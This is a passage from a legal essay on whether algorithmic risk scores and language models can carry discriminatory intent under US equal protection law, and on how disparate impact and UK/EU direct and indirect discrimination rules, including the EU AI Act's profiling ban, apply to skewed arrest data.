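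To apply Diamantis's rule to group B, a court would replace the model with an imaginary clerk who looks up each defendant's neighbourhood, checks how many of its residents police arrested last year, and writes down 5.4% or 3.6%. The court would not infer that the clerk wanted to harm B, so it would not attribute that purpose to the organisation either. A different clerk might give job applicants lower ratings when their messages are in African American English, even when the content is the same. After enough examples, a court might infer a racial motive, and the rule would then support the same inference about a company that used a language model with this pattern. The rule is more useful against unexplained differences in treatment than against a skew that comes from the data.

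Diamantis wrote about corporations, but the users of risk scores are mostly public bodies. Most people who sue a city for violating the Constitution rely on a federal statute, Section 1983. In *Monell v. Department of Social Services* (1978), the Supreme Court held that a city isn't liable under this statute merely because it employs someone who broke the law. The claimant must show that a city policy or custom caused the violation, so treating an algorithm as an employee would not be enough to make the city liable. A formal decision to use a risk score might well count as a policy, but the claimant would still have to prove its purpose.

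### Could the algorithm have the intent?

The remaining possibility is that the algorithm itself had the intent. Huq quickly dismisses this, calling talk of machine intentionality "either premature or a badly poised metaphor". Thomas and Pontón-Núñez, however, proposed in 2022 that an algorithm could have discriminatory intent under a status called *partial legal capacity*.

German law already recognizes partial legal capacity (*Teilrechtsfähigkeit*), which allows an entity to have some legal rights or duties without being a full legal person. An unborn child, for example, can inherit property but can't make a contract. A post on the Oxford Law Blogs (2019) recommends this status for machines because nobody may be responsible for some of the harm they do if they have no legal personality, while full personality may lead people to treat them as human. Partial capacity would give a machine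 only the legal abilities its function requires, without implying anything about its moral worth.

An argument from partial capacity to discriminatory intent needs roughly these steps:

1. An equal protection claim requires a decision-maker with a discriminatory purpose.
2. When a judge relies on a risk score, the algorithm makes part of the decision.
3. The law can give an entity a limited legal capacity without deciding whether it is conscious or deserves rights.
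4. It could therefore give an algorithm the capacity to have a discriminatory purpose.
5. A court could infer that purpose from what the algorithm does, as it does with people and corporations.

The third step is the strongest, because legal systems have created many kinds of artificial person without needing a theory of consciousness. The second step is reasonable when judges follow a score closely, but weaker when they treat it as one factor among many. The argument would also help claimants by giving them a party to accuse when every human involved acted innocently. The algorithm's lack of money is not a serious problem, because a court that found a violation could order the county to stop using the score and give the defendant a new hearing.

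Even if the law treated a model as capable of having a purpose, a court applying *Feeney* to the neighbourhood model would still have to decide whether it gave X a higher score *because* this would harm group B. The training program set the weights to reduce the error in predicting arrests. If the two groups' arrest rates had been equal, the same program would have given both neighbourhoods the same score. So if the model had any purpose, it is best described as predicting arrests, and it harmed B in the process. An algorithm with full legal capacity would therefore have the same defence as the county.

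This defence is available even for a model with the rule "add 3 points for B", although a court would apply strict scrutiny because the rule uses race openly. The defence could be unavailable if somebody trained the model to keep members of B in jail. That person would then have the discriminatory purpose, and the claimant wouldn't need to find another one in the algorithm.

A court could instead decide that the unequal scores are enough to prove the algorithm's purpose. That would help claimants, but it would replace the test of purpose with a test of effects. The court could do that more simply without giving software a legal capacity, so the new legal status would add very little.

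The argument is stronger for language models. In the dialect experiments, a model's rating of a writer fell when the researchers changed only the dialect, so the model responded to the dialect itself. Responding to a dialect is different from choosing a rule *in order to* harm its speakers, but an employer who refuses to hire Black applicants treats them differently by race even if the aim is only to find reliable workers. A claimant might therefore argue that the language model treats people unequally, instead of trying to prove the purpose behind a neutral rule. The claimant would have to persuade the court that dialect was a proxy for race, and that a government is responsible for a distinction that none of its officials chose.

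Officials might also use the algorithm's intent to excuse their own conduct. A legislature could reduce this risk by making the agency liable for whatever its algorithm "intended". But if the agency is liable in any case, it is less clear why the law needs to attribute intent to the algorithm.

### Judging the people who use the model

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) compare an AI program to an agent who works for someone else, creates risks and has no intentions. They argue that the responsible parties are always the people and companies that design, train or use the program. Someone who replaces a human worker with a program should not owe a lower duty of care as a result.

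Ayres and Balkin recommend two methods that the law already uses for people. The first is to *ascribe* an intention. Tort law, which covers civil wrongs, treats people as intending an injury if they act knowing that it is practically certain to follow. Ayres and Balkin would presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. The second is to ignore intention and apply an objective standard, such as whether the people responsible for the program took reasonable care.

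They also explain that the law considers people's mental states because a strict objective rule might make people afraid to do lawful and valuable things. For example, a speaker who could be punished for any statement that frightens somebody may decide to say nothing. This reason for a subjective test doesn't apply to a program, because it has no liberty to protect and can't be frightened into silence.

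Ayres and Balkin apply their approach to defamation and copyright, and it would also fit many lawsuits over risk scores. Whatever the developer's private motives, a court could ask whether a careful developer would have used rearrest as the label without checking how arrest rates differed between groups. Given the published research on arrest data, the answer could often be no.

The presumption about AI programs fits the Equal Protection Clause less well. In *Feeney*, the Supreme Court rejected the idea that a government intends every consequence it can foresee, so courts could not adopt the presumption in equal protection cases without changing the constitutional rule. The Court's reasons for requiring a purpose also differ from the ones Ayres and Balkin discuss. In *Davis* and *McCleskey*, the justices worried about how many laws and sentences they would have to overturn. That concern still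 applies when a program makes the prediction, though a ruling against one risk tool would affect fewer cases than a ruling against a state's whole sentencing system.

Gervais and Nay separate two questions that people often combine. The first, *status*, is whether an AI system is a legal person with rights. The second, *attribution*, is whether the law should treat a system's conduct as intentional for a particular purpose, and who should answer for it. They would deny AI systems personhood but still sometimes treat their conduct as intentional, with a human or a company bearing the responsibility.

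Gervais and Nay base their argument on how courts already use intent. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a man signed a contract to sell a farm and later said it was a joke. The court enforced the sale because the buyer had reasonably taken his words and conduct as serious. Criminal courts infer intent from circumstances, and they convict corporations, which have no minds. Gervais and Nay conclude that legal intent is a tool for distributing responsibility and need not describe anything inside a mind.

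They also tested whether an AI agent shows the sort of persistence that courts often treat as a sign that a person acted on purpose. They told an agent to build a working web server with a login system, then introduced faults such as missing software and corrupted files. In 50 trials, the agent never switched to a different goal, even when it gave up. When a command failed, it usually tried another approach and almost never just repeated the command.

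The experiment covers one simple task with a clear goal. Its result supports attributing that goal to the agent, but not a goal that nobody assigned, such as harming a racial group. A weighted sum can't show persistence, because it produces the same score from the same inputs and makes no attempts.

Gervais and Nay are probably right that courts can attribute intent to something without finding that it has a mind. But, as they stress, intent serves different purposes in different areas of law. In contract law, it protects people who relied on a promise, so it makes sense to judge the promise by how it looked to others. In equal protection law, the Supreme Court has used intent to limit which inequalities count as violations. A court that keeps this limit will want evidence that some official wanted the harm, and attributing the software's conduct to the agency doesn't provide it.

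### What courts have decided

No court is known to have found that a model itself had a discriminatory purpose. In 2020, Brenner et al. called it an open question whether the intent test could ever apply to an algorithm without a malicious designer. In May 2026, Gervais and Nay still presented their criteria for artificial intent as a proposal for courts to adopt.

The best-known ruling on risk scores in sentencing, *State v. Loomis* (2016), did not address intent. Eric Loomis challenged a Wisconsin court's use of the risk-scoring tool COMPAS, mainly under due process, the constitutional right to fair procedures. He objected that its developer kept the formula secret and that the tool used sex as a factor. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed the tool's use. It held that Loomis could check the facts about his record and his answers to the questionnaire, that including sex made the predictions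 more accurate, and that there was too little evidence that the judge had relied on sex in sentencing him.

*Loomis* was not about race or arrest data, and it doesn't bind courts outside Wisconsin. But if a court accepted accuracy as a sufficient reason in a case about race, it might never consider the claimant's main point, that a score can predict arrests accurately and still be wrong about who offends.

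## Discrimination law that does not ask about a state of mind

The claimant from neighbourhood X would probably lose an equal protection case because nobody intended to harm group B. Under some statutes, however, a claimant can win by showing how a rule affects a group, or which characteristic it depends on, without proving that anyone was prejudiced.

### Disparate impact, step by step

The US doctrine began with *Griggs v. Duke Power Company* (1971), a case about jobs that required a high school diploma and passing scores on standardised tests. The Supreme Court held that Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the federal law on job discrimination, forbids neutral requirements that disproportionately exclude a racial minority without sufficient justification. Congress wrote the doctrine into the statute in 1991, as Banks, Charles and colleagues (2026) recount in *Antidiscrimination Law in an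 AI-Pervaded World*.

Suppose an employer buys the neighbourhood model and rejects every applicant with the higher score, which means everyone from X. A court would analyse the case in three steps.

1. The claimant identifies a particular practice and shows that it causes a disparity. If applicants live where their groups do, the employer rejects 80% of B and 20% of A.
2. The employer must then prove that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. It would have to connect a predicted arrest with something that matters at work, such as theft from the till.
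3. If the employer manages this, the claimant can still win by proposing a less discriminatory alternative that would serve the same purpose and that the employer refuses to adopt.

The obvious alternative here is a model that ignores neighbourhood, which has no bearing on who offends. But the claimant would need evidence from outside the arrest records to prove that neighbourhood is irrelevant. If both sides test their models on arrests, the employer's model will look slightly more accurate.

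### Which US rules reach police and courts

Title VII covers this employer, and would cover a police department that screened its own recruits this way. The Fair Housing Act covers a landlord who screens tenants with the same score, and the Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that this act also allows disparate impact claims. Neither law helps a defendant whom a judge jails because of the score.

Among federal rules, Title VI of the Civil Rights Act came closest. It applies to anyone who receives federal money, including many police departments and court systems. The Supreme Court reads the statute as forbidding only intentional discrimination, but from 1966 the Justice Department's regulations also forbade recipients to use "criteria or methods of administration" with a discriminatory effect, which could have included a risk score trained on skewed arrests. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001),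 the Court held that private people could not sue under these regulations, so a defendant depended on a federal agency to enforce them.

The Department of Justice (2025) repealed the effects rule on 10 December 2025, along with related provisions on where recipients of its funds place their facilities, affirmative action and employment. It announced that it would no longer pursue recipients for disparate impact under Title VI. The law firm Pillsbury notes that the department acted without inviting public comment, although some of the provisions were more than 50 years old.

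A few state laws fill part of the gap. The Illinois Civil Rights Act of 2003 forbids state and local government to use methods with a racially discriminatory effect, and lets people sue. A neighbourhood association in Chicago used it to challenge how the city distributed police officers. California's Racial Justice Act of 2020 lets criminal defendants rely on statistics about charges, convictions and sentences without proving a discriminatory purpose. Its drafters wanted to avoid the result in *McCleskey*. That law applies less clearly to a bail score, because bail is set before any conviction or sentence.

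### The federal retreat and the states that went the other way

The repeal carried out an April 2025 executive order in which President Trump made it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". The order required agencies to give such cases low priority and to reconsider pending ones. The Commerce Department changed its Title VI rules in April 2026 (Federal Register, 2026), and the U.S. Department of Transportation has also removed disparate impact from its own rules.

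The Justice Department gave two main reasons: an agency can't forbid what the statute permits, and the threat of liability leads recipients to treat people differently by race to change racial outcomes, which the Equal Protection Clause restricts. The second reason has some force against a county that would give A and B separate cut-offs, but much less against one that stops using rearrest as its label because police catch one group's offenders more often. That county would be correcting a measurement and applying the same formula to everybody.

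In June 2026 the department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, went further, concluding that the federal guidelines on disparate impact in employment are unconstitutional and that the main statute on credit discrimination doesn't create disparate-impact liability. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that the employment opinion neither amends Title VII nor binds courts. Workers can therefore still sue. But Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the opinion complicates employers' decisions about whether to keep testing, so it may discourage them from looking for disparities.

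New York moved in the opposite direction nine days after the Title VI repeal. On 19 December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amendment under which a job practice can be unlawful because of its effect, "even if such a practice was not motivated by discriminatory intent". Hall explains in *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* that the amendment largely confirms what the state's courts already allowed. An employer can defend a practice as job-related and necessary, but only if no less discriminatory practice would meet the need. New York City separately requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. City guidance does not require employers to act on a bad audit result, but a rejected applicant could now use that result as evidence.

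Illinois has also made it a civil rights violation for employers to use AI that has a discriminatory effect. Like New York's amendment, this protects people at work. The new state laws on AI and disparate impact mostly cover areas where federal law already had a rule, while the repeal took away a protection for people dealing with police and courts.

### Do algorithms make these claims harder or easier?

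Banks and colleagues fear that the doctrine is inadequate for the inequalities AI will produce. They think disparate impact is the main legal tool for addressing disparities that nobody intended, and that the Supreme Court may take it away. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Court held that New Haven committed race discrimination when it threw out the results of a firefighter promotion exam after white candidates outscored Black ones. An employer that retrains a hiring model to narrow a racial gap could face the same objection. Banks and colleagues acknowledge that *Ricci* may be narrower, since the candidates had spent months studying for the exam that the city discarded. They have become more worried since *Louisiana v. Callais* (April 2026), in which the Court sharply limited the use of racial effects in voting cases.

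Their other worry, which would remain even if the Court left the doctrine alone, is that a modern model's disparities could grow as its predictions improve, because the model may detect real differences that past injustice produced. The defendant will offer that accuracy as the justification. In the 1960s and 1970s, by contrast, removing an arbitrary barrier such as an unnecessary diploma requirement often made hiring both fairer and more accurate. Courts would also have to choose between conflicting measures of fairness, as in the COMPAS dispute, and disparate impact law gives them little guidance.

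Kim and Eisler (2026), in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, think this pessimism is backwards. A manager may judge two identical applications differently at different times of day. An algorithm is a single process that applies the same criteria each time, and anyone with access can rerun it with altered inputs. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), a class action failed partly because thousands of managers had made their own decisions and the workers could not point to one common practice. By contrast, a federal judge in *Mobley v. Workday* described a company's AI screening system as a "unified policy" and let a nationwide collective action proceed. A claimant can also show a disparity without knowing how an algorithm works, because this requires only its inputs and outputs.

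Kim and Eisler blame the shortage of successful cases on missing information. Applicants often don't know that software rejected them, and they can't see how it treated anyone else. They propose requiring companies to report outcomes by group, giving regulators a right to audit, and sending in fictitious applicants, as housing campaigners have long done.

COMPAS supports Kim and Eisler's first point. Once ProPublica had the scores, it could measure the racial gaps, which would have been very difficult with judges' unrecorded impressions. But rerunning the formula can't show whether the gaps were justified, because the formula contains no record of the offences police missed. Their argument is also weaker for language models, whose bias can change with the wording of a prompt, so an auditor would have to test the exact prompts an employer or agency uses.

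Banks and colleagues give accuracy slightly too much weight when the label is an arrest. A court could reasonably demand evidence about offending before accepting that good prediction requires the disparity.

The two essays also agree more than their titles suggest, as Kim and Eisler concede that correcting a disparity may require a redesign that takes race into account, and that the Constitution may restrict such a redesign. Their optimism seems justified for hiring, where a statute still lets claimants sue using evidence of a disparity. But better evidence would not give most people scored by police or judges a federal claim.

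### Direct discrimination and the swimming pool

Besides indirect discrimination, their version of disparate impact, UK and EU law have a broader idea of *direct* discrimination than US law does.

In the 1980s, Eastleigh council in southern England let people swim free once they reached the state pension age, then 60 for women and 65 for men. Mr and Mrs James were both 61, so she got in free and he had to pay. The council meant only to help pensioners, but in *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990) the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, found direct sex discrimination. According to XpertHR's *Sex discrimination*, the decision made intention, motive, reason and purpose irrelevant. The test was whether Mr James would have received the same treatment but for his sex.

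Direct discrimination generally can't be justified, even by accuracy. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that insurers could not use sex to set premiums, although sex helps to predict claims. By contrast, the Wisconsin court in *Loomis* accepted accuracy as a reason for including sex in a risk score.

If a British police force used the model that adds 3 points for members of B, it would therefore be discriminating directly, whatever its aim and even if some members of B came to no harm. Cloisters' *Identifying direct discrimination in "proxy cases"*, a note from a barristers' chambers, explains that the stricter matching test for proxies doesn't apply when the rule itself uses the characteristic. The UK's Equality Act 2010 covers police decisions but exempts judicial ones, so a judge's use of the score would raise different issues. The EU's directive on race discrimination covers areas such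 as work, education and services, but does not list policing.

### When a learned proxy counts

Few developers would openly include race in a model, so the scope of the law depends on how it treats proxies. Jeremias Adams-Prassl, Reuben Binns and Aislinn Kelly-Lyth argued in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2022) that using some proxies a model learns can amount to direct discrimination, even if nobody chose them for that purpose. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) developed this into a two-part test. The proxy must have an "inextricable" link to the protected characteristic, and it must have significantly influenced the worse treatment.

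UK courts interpret the link strictly. Everyone the criterion disadvantages must have the characteristic, but not everyone with the characteristic has to be disadvantaged. Pension age met this test because only men aged 60 to 64 were denied the free swim that women of the same age could have.

Neighbourhood X fails this test because 200 members of A live there and they get the higher score too. The result would be the same if X were 95% B, because the courts require a fixed link, not just a strong correlation. The EU court has sometimes been more flexible. It found that a workplace ban on large religious or political symbols could be direct discrimination, even though some people wear such symbols for reasons other than religion. But in *Jyske Finans*, where a lender had demanded extra identity checks from a customer born outside the EU, the court held that a person's country of birth doesn't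 establish their ethnic origin. A neighbourhood is probably even weaker evidence of ethnic origin. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) describes the boundary between direct and indirect discrimination as contested and the court's decisions as inconsistent, so the court could decide differently about X.

A combination of features can be an exact proxy for a group even when no single feature is. Suppose a school in X admitted only members of B until 2000 and everyone afterwards. Many of its former pupils now belong to A, and so do many people over 45, but everyone over 45 who attended the school belongs to B. A model that raised the score for that combination would be using an exact proxy for B, perhaps without its developers noticing. Weerts and colleagues think such cases could qualify, but it is unclear how complicated a proxy the courts will accept.

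If a claimant can point to a suspicious pattern, secrecy may hurt the organisation using the model. The law firm Mishcon de Reya warns that the organisation then has to show the protected characteristic wasn't the reason for the decision, which is very difficult if it doesn't understand its own algorithm.

The House of Lords kept a second kind of direct discrimination, in which a characteristic influences the decision-maker's thinking, consciously or not. Kelly-Lyth (2023), in *Algorithmic discrimination at work*, notes that in the UK this covers a manager's implicit bias, so an egalitarian like the one Levy describes could be liable without being a racist. Weerts and colleagues leave this kind aside because the courts have never set out a test for it that could be applied to a machine. A language model that rates African American English lower might fit this kind better than the proxy test,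 since not everyone who writes in the dialect is Black. A court would then have to decide whether a model has anything like a mental process.

Some scholars would make direct discrimination depend again on the decision-maker's reasons. *Distinguishing Between Direct and Indirect Discrimination* (Campbell and Smith, 2022) proposes that someone discriminates directly when they treat a person badly and regard that person's protected characteristic as a factor in favour of doing so. On this account the council probably didn't discriminate directly, because it cared about pensions, not sex. It is also hard to see how a weighted sum could regard anything as a factor in favour of treating someone badly.

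UK law also doesn't generally forbid a developer to know or consider a person's race. *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (2024) suggests that including a protected characteristic may be lawful if it makes a model more accurate without treating protected people less favourably, though there is no legal guidance on this. That condition could be hard to meet with A and B, because a correction that lowers some scores in B by raising others in A might give members of A a claim.

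### An indirect claim for neighbourhood X

Since the neighbourhood model probably isn't direct discrimination, the claimant would turn to indirect discrimination. The gap in who gets the high score easily counts as a "particular disadvantage". The force must then identify a legitimate aim and show that the score is an appropriate and necessary way to pursue it.

Philipp Hacker argues that an accurate model will usually pass this last stage, because no human method predicts as well. Kelly-Lyth replies that a model's accuracy may only reflect an unequal world. For example, a hiring tool can correctly predict whom biased managers will promote. Courts could demand an explanation of why each feature serves the aim, instead of accepting the accuracy figure.

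Existing case law may not require that explanation, but the reply suits arrest data especially well. If the force aims to prevent offences, a feature that predicts only where police make arrests does not further that aim. The claimant should win if the survey of offending is available, but without it a court might accept the force's accuracy figures.

### An EU ban and a British duty

Two further rules apply to policing without requiring the claimant to prove a disparity. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans AI systems that assess or predict a person's risk of committing a crime based solely on profiling the person or assessing their personality traits and characteristics. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and companies that break it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. Each member state decides to what extent its public authorities can be fined.

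The Act's preamble lists place of residence among the characteristics that should not be enough to judge someone. A police force in the EU would therefore break the law if it scored residents of X as more likely to offend based on their address alone, even if the score were unbiased and perfectly calibrated.

The ban has large exceptions, however. It doesn't cover a tool that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked directly to criminal activity. The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines also treat forecasts about places as generally outside the ban. The same force could thus use the same arrests to send more patrols to X, and the feedback loop would continue. Because of the word "solely", a tool that combines profiling with other relevant facts may count as high-risk rather than banned.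 It would then be subject to duties on matters such as data quality and human oversight, which take effect later than the ban.

In Britain, the *public sector equality duty* requires public bodies to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. The Court of Appeal applied this duty to software in *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020). Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, had challenged the force's use of live facial recognition, in which cameras in Cardiff compared the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. The court found that the force had breached the duty because it had never tried to satisfy itself that the software was free of unacceptable racial or sex bias.

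The court did not find that the software was biased. The judges called it understandable that the manufacturer had kept details of its training data secret for commercial reasons, but held that the police force could not delegate its own duty to a supplier. They also held that having an officer check each match before anyone acted on it was not enough.

A force that bought a risk score would similarly have to investigate it before using it and keep checking afterwards. If the score was trained on arrests, a serious investigation would examine how arrest rates per offence differ between groups. Under *Feeney*, by contrast, an American agency takes on little legal risk by staying ignorant. But the duty to investigate concerns only the process, so a force that studied the problem carefully and had a reason to go ahead could comply and still use a skewed tool, though it might then lose an indirect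 discrimination claim.

### What the law gives up by ignoring motive

Under these rules, people can get a remedy without proving that anyone was prejudiced. This suits cases involving skewed arrest records, because records can be skewed even when they are kept honestly. An agency may also find it easier to withdraw a faulty model if doing so doesn't mean admitting bigotry.

The drawback of this approach is that a finding carries less blame. "Direct discrimination" in UK law covers both an employer who despises women and a council that gave pensioners a free swim. A finding of indirect discrimination is milder still, since it means a rule did unjustified harm. People who have suffered real contempt may feel that neither finding describes what happened to them.

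The law often provides stronger remedies for intentional discrimination. Title VII allows compensatory and punitive damages for intentional discrimination but not for disparate impact, where a worker may get back pay or a change of policy. In Britain, a court that finds unintentional indirect discrimination must consider other remedies before it awards damages. A claimant who wins without proving intent may therefore still face the question of intent when seeking damages.

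Motive also matters for preventing further discrimination. Under a test of effects, a court could order the county to stop using the model whether the skew came from the hostile clerk or from honest records. But if the inquiry ends with the disparity in the scores, the clerk may stay in the job and skew next year's arrest records too.
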